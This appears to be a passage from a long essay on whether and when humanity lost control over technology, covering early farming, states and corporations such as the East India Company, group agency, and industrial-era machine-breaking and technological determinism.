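Some societies farmed for only part of the year. The Nambikwara of Brazil, one of Graeber and Wengrow's examples, kept gardens near their villages in the rainy season and foraged in small bands in the dry season. Others hardly farmed at all. Many peoples of California planted tobacco, so they knew how to grow things, but didn't take up the maize grown further east. Aboriginal Australians knew farmers from the islands to the north and lived on land where crops would have grown well, yet Australia remained a continent of foragers until the late eighteenth century.

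Early farmers in Britain seem to have changed their minds about growing cereals. Farmers brought wheat and barley there around 4000 BC. The archaeologists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that people in most of Britain largely gave up cereals from about 3300 BC, and gathered hazelnuts and kept cattle and pigs instead. Intensive cereal farming returned only around 1500 BC, so the people who raised Stonehenge's large stones may have grown little grain.

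Critics of this interpretation argue that nuts may look more important than they were, because cooks threw hazelnut shells on the fire, where they charred and survived, while grain survived only if somebody burned it by accident. Rosie Bishop studied the Scottish evidence and found that people there continued to grow cereals. Even if Stevens and Fuller are right about the rest of Britain, people there gave up only the cereal-growing part of farming and kept their herds.

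Some societies have continued to combine foraging with farming or herding into modern times, but more have relied mostly on either wild or farmed food. Bowles and Choi use a survey of 870 small-scale societies, most of which ethnographers described around the mid-twentieth century. About 23% got at most 15% of their food from farming or herding, and another 23% got at least 85% from it. Only 21% got between 35% and 65% of their food this way.

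### Why it was hard to go back

*Spread of the cycles* (Lenton and Scheffer, 2024) describes a theory of why people could give up early farming and why they later couldn't. Foraging gets less rewarding as more people do it in the same area, because they have to walk further for less food. But clearing another garden yields about as much as clearing the last one, as long as there is spare land. So once an area fills up, some people start to plant. If the population falls again, they can stop.

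Farmers can't all go back to foraging once there are more of them than wild food can support. Diamond estimated that foragers had a child about every four years, because a mother had to carry each one until it could keep up, while farmers could have one every two years. If the descendants of one foraging family settle and farm the 60 square kilometres that fed it, and their population grows by 0.5% a year, there will be 40 families after about 740 years. If all 40 wanted to forage again, 39 of them would have to find another 60 square kilometres each.

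In this account, each generation sensibly plants a little more to feed the children it already has. A good harvest helps for a while, until more children survive and the food per person falls again. One family could probably still give up farming, if it remembered how to hunt and there was game left. But the whole community couldn't do so at once, because there wouldn't be enough game for everyone.

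Farming also changed the land. Lenton and Scheffer point out that people burned forest to clear it and that their animals then ate the young trees, so the old woods didn't grow back. This left less for any foragers nearby to live on, even if no farmer ever attacked them.

The theory fits Britain fairly well. Stevens and Fuller think the British population was falling when people gave up cereals, and fewer people would have made it easier to live on nuts and cattle. Graeber and Wengrow's examples are also of people moving in and out of farming where populations were small, so they don't show that the crowded farming villages of later times could have done the same.

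### Grain and early states

The population trap works without a government, but in *Against the Grain* (2017), the American political scientist James C. Scott argued that early states made it even harder to leave farming. Wheat, barley and rice ripen above ground and all at about the same time, so a tax collector can see, measure and carry away the crop. Cassava and potatoes can stay in the soil until the family wants to eat them, and a collector would have to dig them up. Rulers therefore preferred subjects who lived in one place and grew grain. Scott thinks the walls of early cities may have kept taxpayers in as well as enemies out, and that rulers used captives to replace people who had died or run away.

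States did not start farming, however. Bowles and Choi compare the date of the first domesticated crop in several regions with the date of the first state:

| Region | First crop (years ago) | First state (years ago) | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-west Asia | 11,500 | 5,500 | 6,000 |
| Northern Peru | 10,000 | 2,200 | 7,800 |
| Mexico | 9,000 | 2,400 | 6,600 |
| China | 8,000 | 4,100 | 3,900 |
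| West Africa | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |

Scott also emphasises that in south-west Asia thousands of years passed between the start of grain farming and the first kings and taxes, so one didn't lead straight to the other. He adds that until about four hundred years ago foragers, herders and independent cultivators still occupied around a third of the world. Many people who lived near the edge of a state could leave, and he thinks many did.

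### What one band's refusal could achieve

Graeber and Wengrow are right that many people were free to refuse farming, some of them for thousands of years, but this is compatible with Assadi's argument. Suppose 1,000 bands each decide for themselves whether to farm, and 990 refuse. The ten that accept grow slightly faster and split whenever they get too big. Nobody overrules the other 990, who can go on refusing for centuries, until a band comes back to its winter camp and finds a field there. Over several thousand years, even a growth advantage too small to notice in a lifetime is enough for the farmers to spread onto the other bands' land.

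If ten of 1,000 foraging bands took up farming, the other 990 could keep it out of their own camps but could not stop the ten. The foragers who held out longest were separated from farmers by sea, as in Australia, or lived in deserts, rainforest or the far north, where crops grew badly. When farmers with ships and guns reached Australia and California, the right to refuse farming gave the foragers there very little protection.

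A defender of Graeber and Wengrow could reply that the farmers' advantage was not constant. If enough people had kept going back to foraging, as some did, farming might never have taken over. That is a good reason to doubt that the outcome was inevitable, but it doesn't show that anyone controlled it. The foragers would have kept their way of life because farming happened to lose its appeal to their neighbors, not because they had decided to keep it.

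### Farming as a date of loss

Farming changed how people lived, and it explains why many of them could no longer move away or go back to foraging. It is harder to treat farming as the single moment when humanity lost control of technology, because it reached different places thousands of years apart and states did some of the damage later.

The strongest objection to the idea that farming took the choice away is that humanity as a whole had no control over technology to lose. Bowles and Choi estimate that about 5 million people were alive at the end of the ice ages, in tens of thousands of largely independent groups. As in earlier prehistory, these scattered bands had no way to set a common goal. A forager in Australia couldn't have objected to people growing barley in Syria, because she had no way of hearing about it.

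Many smaller groups did lose control they had once had. Within its own territory, a band could refuse a new way of life, or try it and give it up, until farming eventually took away both options. Farmers gained the ability to store food for the winter and decide what grew near their homes, though often their neighbours lost out as a result. Many foragers along the Danube began to lose these options about 7,500 years ago, and Australia's foragers began to lose them in 1788.

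## Did states and companies take control?

The fleet that brought convicts to Australia in 1788 sailed on the British government's orders, and three of its ships went on to China to load tea for the East India Company. Runciman (2023) argues in *The Handover* that people have given much of their control to states and companies like these. He calls modern states and corporations artificial versions of ourselves, and says people built them to make life safer and easier, but they then took over the planet.

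He thinks these organisations have powers that no person has. They can outlive all their members, and they follow procedures that work no matter who holds the posts. For example, a government can promise a pension to someone who will retire in forty years, when every current minister will have left office.

The Roman Empire and the Catholic Church also lasted for centuries. Runciman thinks the main difference is that modern states and companies are easy to copy. People can set up similar ministries and firms in very different places, which he thinks helps explain why Denmark and South Korea are both rich. Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman’s armchair politics*, replies that feudalism also spread across much of the globe, and that colonialism and revolution made today's states very different from one another.

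### Hobbes's artificial man

Runciman takes the idea of an artificial agent from *Leviathan* (1651), by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes begins by arguing that if a heart is a kind of spring and joints are wheels, then a watch has a sort of artificial life. He says people can go further and make an "artificial man", the state, which is bigger and stronger than the natural men it protects. Hobbes had seen the English Civil War and wanted a state that would keep the peace whoever was in charge. He knew that some monarchs would be fools, but he preferred monarchy because he thought a foolish ruler was better than an endless fight over who should rule.

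Runciman calls the state an artificial person, in an old sense of "person" that comes from the word for an actor's mask. When a minister signs a treaty, she speaks for the state, and her successors have to keep the treaty after she has gone. Runciman doesn't mean that the state is literally a robot or that it thinks. The historian George Dyson interpreted Hobbes's state as something like a brain spread across many people, but Runciman answers that it moves as a watch does, with no intelligence of its own, and is no smarter than the people in it.

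Hobbes was less fond of corporations than of the state. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), he thought of them as lesser states inside a greater one, like worms in a man's entrails.

### When was the handover?

Runciman dates the start of the modern state to the seventeenth century and that of the modern corporation to the eighteenth and nineteenth. In the past two centuries, economic growth took off and life expectancy more than doubled. Runciman calls this change in how people live the First Singularity. Futurists use "the Singularity" for a time when machines will transform human life, and he argues that states and corporations have already done so once. The First Singularity therefore falls mostly in the industrial age, but the handover to states and corporations that he thinks made it possible began earlier.

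Eagleton mocks Runciman for dating the new institutions to "the 17th, 18th, or 19th century". The dates matter because a gap of a century or more between a supposed cause and its effect leaves room for other causes. Runciman mentions science, capitalism and luck as rival explanations, and he claims only that states and corporations "facilitated" the change.

### Patents, debt and war

States and companies influence the direction of technology partly by deciding which inventions make money. England's Statute of Monopolies of 1624 allowed inventors a monopoly on a new product or process for up to 14 years. Such a monopoly has value only if courts enforce it and people will buy the invention, so it does not reward a doctor who discovers that washing hands prevents infection, because the doctor has no product to sell.

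Public debt let governments buy ships and guns with taxes they hadn't yet collected. In 1694 investors lent the English government £1.2 million for its war with France, and in return the government let them form the Bank of England. Much of the money went to the navy. Britain didn't pay off its last undated bonds until 2015, and some of that debt went back to the eighteenth century, so taxpayers were still paying for decisions that nobody alive had made.

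States pay for technology directly. In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman, 2023), Runciman calls war the great engine of innovation, because a state that fears for its survival will fund projects that would get a company's directors fired. He says the American government wasted more money during the Second World War than any organisation ever had, but that war and the Cold War also led to the internet. The Pentagon chose to fund the internet's forerunner in the 1960s, largely so that researchers could share computers, but it did not decide what the internet became.

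Companies also decide which ideas spread. Runciman points out that selling books by post was about a century old when Jeff Bezos founded Amazon. In Runciman's view, Bezos's achievement was building a company that could do it on an enormous scale.

### The East India Company

In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the East India Company, a group of London merchants, a monopoly on English trade with Asia. The merchants wanted to buy pepper and other spices to resell. By the middle of the eighteenth century, anyone with £500 of the Company's stock could vote each year for its 24 directors, who sent instructions to its officials in India.

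The directors generally did not want an empire, because wars cost money. But in 1757 one of the Company's officers, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. A letter took about six months to reach India, so a war could be over before the directors' objections arrived. Their officials also had their own goals, since they could make fortunes in Bengal through private trade and gifts from local rulers.

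| Who | What they mainly wanted | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Dividends | Who the directors were |
| Directors | Profitable trade | Orders and appointments, months late |
| Officials in India | Fortune and reputation | Wars, treaties and taxes, on the spot |
| Parliament | Revenue and national power | The Company's powers, by law |
| Weavers and taxpayers in Bengal | Fair prices and enough food | Very little, short of flight or revolt |

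Of these, only Parliament could change the Company's purpose, and it did so slowly. In 1784 it put the Company under a government board and declared that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered large parts of India anyway. By the time he left in 1805, the directors had turned against his costly wars, but Britain kept most of the land he had taken. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. In 1858, after a great rebellion, Parliament transferred rule of India from the Company to the Crown.

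The East India Company changed how people worked and what they built. Its agents in Bengal pressed weavers to work for it at low prices. In 1839, when it no longer traded, the Company had an iron steamship called the *Nemesis* built for war, a ship that the merchants of 1600 could not have imagined. Britain used the ship against China soon afterwards.

This history partly supports Runciman. The Company outlived its founders and did things they had never intended. But people made the decisions at each step, and the trouble was that those who could act were mostly not those who had to live with the results. Runciman distinguishes a group's collective strength from its collective decisions, and gives the slaves who built Egypt's pyramids as an example of people who supplied only the strength. Bengal's taxpayers played a similar role by paying for the Company's armies.

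He also tells Lewis that even the most powerful companies today lack an army and a currency, which states have kept for themselves. Facebook announced a currency called Libra in 2019 and gave it up after officials opposed it.

### Can a group have goals of its own?

If a group's goals are always just those of some of its members, people who hand control to a company are handing it to other people. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a group can have goals of its own. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes one theory that a corporation exists only because the law creates it, and another that it develops its own interests. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, Kuipers (2012) calls corporations intelligent agents that already share the planet with us.

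The philosopher Christian List defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has some state it would like them to be in, and can act accordingly. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) explains that he thinks firms, courts and states can literally meet this definition. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), his co-author Philip Pettit contrasts them with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A company has procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change, and they still work after its staff have been replaced.

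But a company could have procedures and still only add up what its members want. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, uses an example to show why this can fail. Three employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electric shocks. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss of pay.

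| | Serious danger? | Does it work? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **B** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **C** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. If the three vote only on the last question, they unanimously keep the rise, although a majority accepts each reason for giving it up. If a chairperson instead takes a vote on each reason and derives the decision from the results, they lose a rise that all three wanted to keep. They could also overrule the majority on one of the reasons, for instance by recording that the danger isn't serious when two of them think it is.

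A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. In List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the two philosophers prove that no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of consistent individual views
- treat all members equally
- settle every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question
- always give the group a complete and consistent set of views

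A group that insists on being consistent must therefore sometimes override its members. Pettit adds that this can happen over time. A parliament might vote for cheap electricity one year, for importing less fuel the next and against burning coal the year after. It might then find that these votes commit it to nuclear power stations that most of its members dislike. Pettit concludes that such groups have minds of their own in a limited sense, without any collective consciousness.

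There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, members who understand the procedure can manipulate it. If A expects a vote on each reason, he can pretend to think the danger isn't serious. The group then votes two to one that it isn't, and everyone keeps the pay rise. Second, the members can change the procedure. So a group can reach a decision that none of its members wanted without the members losing control of the group. They lose control only if they can no longer revise the decision or the rules that produced it.

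Human groups also depend on their members' cooperation. Pettit says that members must knowingly play their parts, though they may do so only because the alternative is starvation. In November 2023 the board of the AI company OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Runciman, speaking to Lewis a few days later, took this to show that an organisation's internal structure matters as much as the cleverness of its people and machines. But although the board had followed its procedure, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was soon back.

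### Did people gain control instead?

The main objection to Runciman's date is that people can do little together without organisations. The ten farmers had no control over their groundwater until they had a council, which is a very small government. Countries could agree to ban ozone-damaging chemicals because they had governments to sign and enforce the agreement. On this view, the rise of states and companies increased collective control, even if Rome had shown long before that large numbers of people could act together.

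Runciman accepts much of this. He tells Lewis that people are lucky to live under impersonal institutions, because personal rule is inefficient, corrupt and dangerous. Donohoe (2023), in *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman’s The Handover*, quotes him as saying that agencies able to make decisions and take responsibility for them have "made our world possible". But Runciman replies that the same powers allow states and companies to do enormous harm, and that people can't be sure of keeping them under control. If the world ends through war or the exhaustion of its resources, he writes, states and corporations will have done it.

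However, Runciman doesn't think control has gone for good. He cites a rough estimate that 100 corporations are responsible, mostly indirectly, for 70% of carbon emissions, and argues that it would be easier to change those corporations than everyone's habits. That may be too hopeful, because much of the 70% comes from customers burning the fuel these companies sell, and those customers could buy it elsewhere. Smith writes in *Cyborgs Old & New* that Runciman even sees states and corporations as the best means of restraining AI.

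States and corporations don't exist independently of voters or shareholders, and Donohoe, an Irish government minister when he wrote his review, concludes that they have no life of their own. But a traffic jam doesn't exist independently of drivers either, and they can't simply decide to end it. Donohoe's stronger argument is that companies depend on laws that states make, which is why Parliament could dismantle the East India Company.

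Other reviewers object to Runciman's "we". Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman* argues that nobody ever created a corporation to make lives safer or happier, because profit shapes corporations and power shapes states. Merion West's *The Handover* accuses him of ignoring class domination. Eagleton asks whether "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, and calls the process "a smash-and-grab" instead of a handover. The East India Company's history supports Eagleton, since the Company took control from Bengal's weavers by force and its shareholders and officials profited.

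Eagleton also complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and seems to use it to mean merely "collective". If so, the claim that control passed to artificial agents may mean little more than that large organisations became powerful, though it would still matter who ran them and who could stop them.

### A loss or a transfer?

Humanity as a whole could not have lost control to states and companies in the seventeenth century, because people in places as far apart as Bengal, London and Sydney Harbour had never had a way to make decisions together. Many smaller groups did lose control, but usually to particular people, such as a tax collector or a company's agent. Most of what Runciman describes is therefore a transfer of control, often a forced one.

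States also created some new control over technology. A government can require a safer design or forbid a machine across a whole country, which no band or village could do. Where citizens can vote a government out, they have some say in how it uses that power. But a government's authority stops at the border. Parliament could overrule the East India Company, but no one could overrule both Britain and France when they borrowed money to build warships against each other.

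## Did industrialisation end control about 200 years ago?

Before about 1800, European towns and rulers sometimes banned machines within their own borders. The best argument for dating the loss of control to industrialisation is that such bans then stopped working. Britain's government began to protect machines from the workers they displaced, other countries had to keep up with Britain, and refusing the machines became too damaging for anyone.

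### Stockings and ribbons

The best-known refusal concerns William Lee, an English clergyman who invented a stocking-knitting machine in 1589. In the usual telling, Elizabeth I denied him a patent because the machine would put her poor subjects out of work. Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) traces this to a history of the trade that Gravenor Henson published in 1831. Henson got the story from old stocking makers, one of whom had started his apprenticeship in 1711, more than a century after the event. Henson was also a trade union leader who wanted the government to regulate the industry, so a story about a queen protecting workers suited his purposes.

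Even in Henson's version, Elizabeth had other reasons. She was disappointed that the machine made woollen stockings instead of silk ones, and she thought a monopoly on everyone's stockings was too important to give to one man. She didn't forbid the machine. Lee kept improving it, moved to France when nobody in England would pay him, and died there in 1610. By the 1620s machine knitting was an established trade.

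The ribbon loom, which could weave four to six ribbons at once, is a better example. Karl Marx collected stories about it in *Capital*, in a passage reproduced by Bibliomania. In one of them, which reached him third-hand, the mayor of Danzig feared that the loom would put many people out of work and had its inventor secretly strangled or drowned. In Leiden, where weavers began to use the loom in 1629, riots forced the town council to prohibit it. Frey and Rahbari write in *Automation and its enemies* that many European cities banned automatic looms in the seventeenth century for fear of unrest.

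These bans gave a town some control over work inside its walls, but they could not stop the loom from spreading elsewhere. Around 1670, weavers in Basel built one from a Dutch design, and the Historisches Museum Basel credits the loom with giving them an advantage over their French competitors. The Holy Roman Emperor banned the loom throughout Germany in 1685 and again in 1719, which suggests that people had ignored the first ban. A town that refused the loom could protect its weavers' jobs only as long as customers didn't buy cheaper ribbons from elsewhere.

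Guilds, the associations that governed skilled trades, could also keep out new methods. A *Book review* of Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* reports his view that guilds delayed most of the key inventions of the early Industrial Revolution, apart from the steam engine, by a century or two. Some economic historians doubt that guilds had so much influence, because invention surged in the eighteenth century under institutions much like those of 1300.

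### Parliament and the Luddites

English law had once restricted machines too. In the 1550s Parliament banned gig mills, which used rollers to raise the nap on woollen cloth. Skilled cloth workers still appealed to that law two and a half centuries later, but Parliament repealed it in 1809.

In 1811, knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking stocking frames in the name of an imaginary leader called Ned Ludd. The frames were developed from William Lee's, and many of these Luddites had worked on them all their lives. They mostly objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings with cheap, untrained labour. The risings spread to Yorkshire, where men attacked machines for finishing cloth, and to Lancashire, where they attacked power looms.

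The knitters also tried legal means. In 1812 Henson led a campaign for a law to regulate the trade, and the House of Commons passed a weakened version, but the House of Lords rejected it. Parliament had already introduced the death penalty for destroying machinery in 1769, as FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers* notes, and had extended it to breaking stocking frames in 1812. The government also sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal in 1808.

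### Why did the government back the machines?

Britain's rulers gained from mechanisation, while the workers who opposed it had little political power. Frey (2019), in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*, says that average real wages stagnated between 1770 and 1840 while output per worker grew by 46%, and that industrialists' rate of profit doubled. Working people, who had never agreed to this, petitioned Parliament to stop the machines, and some rioted when that failed.

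In Frey's account, as FEPS summarises it, rivalry with other states for power and empire also persuaded Britain's elites that holding back new technology would weaken the country abroad. A seventeenth-century town council that allowed the ribbon loom risked a riot and gained little, so a ban was the safe choice. A ban was riskier for a British minister in 1812, who was fighting Napoleon with money that came partly from trade in machine-made cotton. Frey and Rahbari suggest that Britain may have industrialised first because its governments were the first to side with inventors against rioters.

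This fits Milner and Solstad's finding that countries adopt technology faster when power is more evenly spread among states. But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because European states had fought one another for centuries while their cities kept banning looms. Rulers also had to believe that machines would make the country stronger, and they had to be able to put down the riots that followed.

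### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Farm workers traditionally spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks with a hand tool called a flail. This work could provide half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine increased output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent and spread across England. Over the next two years more than 3,000 incidents followed, including machine-breaking, arson and attacks on officials. Farmers received threatening letters in the name of a mythical "Captain Swing".

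In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those listed in official farming surveys, and matched them to riot records in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

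This comparison could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where workers already seemed likely to riot. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soils, so parishes with only heavy clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy clay. Light-soil parishes had seen no more unrest than heavy-soil ones before 1830, but they had much more that year. From this difference, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

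That is probably far too many for one real machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had advertisements for one. If advertisements reveal only about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect is roughly 0.7 riots per machine. The poor harvest of 1830 may also have hit wheat-growing parishes harder for reasons unrelated to machines. Still, the riots were clearly linked to the machines to some extent, and the link was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns, where workers who lost their winter income had fewer other jobs.

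The government put down the riots with troops and set up special courts that passed 252 death sentences. It reprieved most of the condemned but transported hundreds of others to Australia. Some local authorities were more willing to compromise. In Norfolk, magistrates publicly advised farmers to stop using threshing machines, much as the council in Leiden had given way to its weavers. But local authorities could no longer decide the matter themselves, and the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked magistrates who gave such advice.

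Yet the rioters seem to have slowed the spread of the machines. In an earlier working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, Voth and Caprettini (2017) compared parishes where rioters had broken machines with parishes further away. Between 1832 and 1853, a parish at an average distance from the nearest broken machine adopted 42% more labour-saving machinery than a parish where rioters had broken one. It also had a third more inventors in the ten years after the riots. The 2020 article leaves these results out, so they deserve less weight than the rest. If they are right, labourers without a vote delayed a technology that Parliament supported. Threshing machines still became standard on English farms later in the century.

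### Carlyle, Butler and Ellul

In *Signs of the Times* (1829), the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle called his period the Age of Machinery and saw it as a break with the past. He worried less about looms than about the new habit of treating education, religion and politics as machinery too. People who wanted something done founded a society with a committee and a printed prospectus. But Carlyle didn't conclude that control had gone for good. He ended by saying that people had forged these chains themselves and could break them. The essay is evidence of what one observer felt in 1829.

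Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, went further in *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper. He compared machines to a new kind of life that people were breeding and that was evolving much faster than plants or animals. He thought a man who spent his day feeding a boiler already served the machine, and he predicted that machines would one day keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs. He called for the destruction of every machine. He wrote that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection proved that humanity's servitude had already begun.

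Butler was at least half joking, but his last point deserves an answer. By 1863 Britain could not have given up its machines without mass hunger, so by the standard of reversal it had lost control. But a country can depend on its machines without serving them. A city, for example, can't do without water pipes but can still decide where to lay them and what goes into the water.

The French thinker Jacques Ellul made the most systematic argument that industrialisation ended human control of technology, in a 1954 book translated as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether for weaving cloth, training athletes or running an office. Until the eighteenth century, Ellul argued, technique was only one part of life. Each region had its own methods, and custom, religion and taste limited where people used them. Then several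 conditions came together, including a growing population, a long accumulation of inventions and an economy that could use them. Groups such as guilds and village communities also lost their hold on their members. Revolutionary France, for example, abolished its guilds in 1791. Individuals on their own were much less able to resist the spread of technique.

After that, in Ellul's view, choice became automatic. If a surgeon can measure that one operation saves more patients than another, she doesn't really choose between them. He thought people in every field were coming to decide this way. One efficient method also requires others, so technique grows without anyone planning it.

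The meaning of "efficient" is often unclear, however. Suppose a farmer pays threshers £20 for a winter's work, and a machine would do it for £12. The machine saves him £8, but if the parish then has to pay the threshers' families £10 in poor relief, the parish as a whole is £2 worse off. Whether the machine is efficient depends on whose costs count, and someone has to decide that. Ellul's argument is stronger where competition imposes one measure, as when a weaver loses customers to a rival's cheaper ribbon. His theory is also hard to test. If Parliament limits how factories use machines and sends inspectors to check, he can describe the inspectors' methods as more technique, so even successful control looks like a loss of control.

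### Heilbroner's epoch

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, defended a milder kind of determinism. He thought technology develops in a roughly fixed order because each stage needs the knowledge and skills of the one before. Hero of Alexandria made a toy steam engine in ancient times, but a useful engine needed large iron cylinders with closely fitting pistons, which even James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to get. Heilbroner also thought machines shape how people work. A hand mill suited a craftsman who worked at home in his own time, while a steam mill needed workers who arrived when the engine started. He doubted that anyone could say whether capitalists or commissars would run a computerised society, but he was sure it would have technicians and bureaucrats.

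He then listed his own objections. Some societies hardly try to invent new machines, and those that do can direct their efforts. For example, manufacturers in France and later in England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not become established there because it lacked government interest or a ready market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

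After these concessions, Heilbroner confined technological determinism to one period. Once markets governed both invention and its spread, technical change arrived like an impersonal force. Governments might have softened its effects, but the prevailing belief in leaving markets alone discouraged them. From the mid-nineteenth century, science also drove technical change. Heilbroner concluded that determinism is a problem of the age of "high capitalism and low socialism", when people have unleashed technical change but their means of guiding it are still rudimentary. He expected it to last until there was far more public control over technology than there was in 1967.

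The most careful argument for the industrial date is that institutions can fail without getting weaker if new machines start to arrive faster. This argument doesn't depend on earlier societies having had strong institutions for controlling technology. A town council or guild that could have dealt with one new machine in a generation would have had little hope of keeping up with a dozen. Over two centuries passed between Lee's first frame and the Luddites, whereas the number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from roughly 240,000 around 1820 to about 40,000 by 1850.

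Heilbroner doesn't show, however, that the means of guiding technology were better before industrialisation. The Leiden council could protect its own ribbon weavers, but nobody could have set a policy on looms for all of Europe. He also blames a belief in free markets for keeping governments from acting, which suggests that they had some ability to act and chose not to use it. And because he includes "low socialism", he can't blame markets alone. Soviet planners could reject a machine, but they usually had reason to accept it because they wanted as much output as possible.

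### Who chose the machines?

Parliament could send an army to protect the stocking frame, so somebody had a say in whether the frame stayed. On this view, what happened in Britain was a defeat for workers, and calling it a loss of control hides who won. Marx and Melman make this objection to all talk of runaway technology, and the British case offers good evidence for it. Parliament repealed the ban on gig mills, rejected Henson's bill and made frame-breaking a capital crime. Few working men could vote until 1867.

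A defender of the industrial date can reply that foreign competition left Parliament little choice. This is plausible for cotton, which Britain sold all over the world, but less so for threshing machines. From 1815 the Corn Laws restricted imports of foreign grain, so Parliament could have banned the machines without British farmers immediately losing the wheat market to foreign ones. Landowners dominated both houses and stood to gain from cheaper threshing. Their interests explain the decision on threshing machines better than foreign pressure does.

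Later laws also show that Parliament could change how people used machines. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and appointed inspectors. An act of 1844 required owners to fence off dangerous machinery, and one of 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. The inspectors gave the government a regular way to find out what was happening in the mills and act on it, which it had lacked in 1812. But Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* that when the law shortened the working day, mill owners ran their machines faster to get as much work out of fewer hours.

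These laws controlled conditions in the mills, but nobody in Parliament was deciding whether Britain should become a country of factories. The vote hasn't settled that kind of question either. Frey thinks the main difference between the Luddites and workers today is that workers can now vote. Yet Frey and Rahbari cite a 2017 survey in which 85% of Americans favoured restricting the use of machines to hazardous work, and the United States has no such law. (Support in a survey costs nothing. The same people might object if the law doubled the price of a car.)

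### More room to choose

Industrialisation also made many people rich enough to turn down an advantage. A family that needs £30 a year to live and earns £32 has to take nearly any method of work that pays better, however unpleasant, but a family that earns £120 can refuse the extra money and keep its evenings free. Frey and Rahbari cite an estimate that income per person doubled every 6,000 years before 1750 and has doubled every 50 years since. If poverty makes people adopt whatever works best, humanity may have had the most freedom to choose in the past two centuries.

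Assadi takes this possibility seriously, even though he thinks competition drove the spread of farming. Many modern countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, they often restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and burning fossil fuels costs them money through illness and lost work. Some constitutions and religious traditions have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

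This seems to contradict Frey's view that rivalry between states helped mechanisation prevail, but the two accounts mostly describe different times. The rivalry Frey describes mattered while most British workers were still poor, and wages lagged behind output until about 1840. The wealth that gave ordinary people more choice came later. A rich country may also be free to refuse a technology that offers a small advantage, yet feel unable to refuse a weapon.

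Assadi gives two reasons why the freedom may not last. First, if there is a limit to the wealth people can get from a fixed stock of resources, incomes must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push them back towards subsistence. Second, technology has been changing too fast for competition to eliminate the less effective institutions. An institution that suited the age of steam had little time to spread before electricity changed what was useful. If technology ever stops changing, the societies that make best use of it will have time to displace the others.

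### Dream time and cultural drift

The American economist Robin Hanson agrees that selection has weakened and thinks this is dangerous. In 2009 he called the present a "dream time". As he recalls in Overcoming Bias' *Dreamtime Drift*, he argued that our distant ancestors lived closer to subsistence than we do, in more fragmented worlds, and behaved in ways better adapted to survival, and that our distant descendants will too. People today are wealthy enough to cushion their mistakes, so they can hold wildly false beliefs and still live long, happy lives.

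He has since turned this into a theory of cultural drift, which he explains in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025). He argues that a culture stays well adapted only if there are many different cultures, the ones that work badly tend to fail, and each changes slowly from within. In the 1700s there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and poverty eliminated those that worked badly. Today they have merged into something close to a single world culture. Its members are too rich to suffer much for its errors, and they admire people who change it. So culture now changes quickly, with almost nothing to keep it adaptive. His main example is falling birth rates, which he thinks helped bring down ancient Greece and Rome.

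If Hanson is right, people have escaped much of the pressure that Dafoe describes without gaining control. Freedom from pressure only means that bad choices go unpunished. If the ten farms found a lake under their land, each could pump as much as it liked without harming the others. They would no longer need a council, but they still wouldn't have decided together what the valley should look like in fifty years.

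Parts of this are doubtful. The world still contains very different cultures, as Hanson partly admits when he predicts that groups with large families, such as the Amish and the Haredim, may replace the present civilisation. If they do, selection has slowed but hasn't stopped. The Amish number about 400,000, and their population has been doubling roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would equal today's world population in a little under 300 years, though they would run out of farmland long before then and many of their children might leave.

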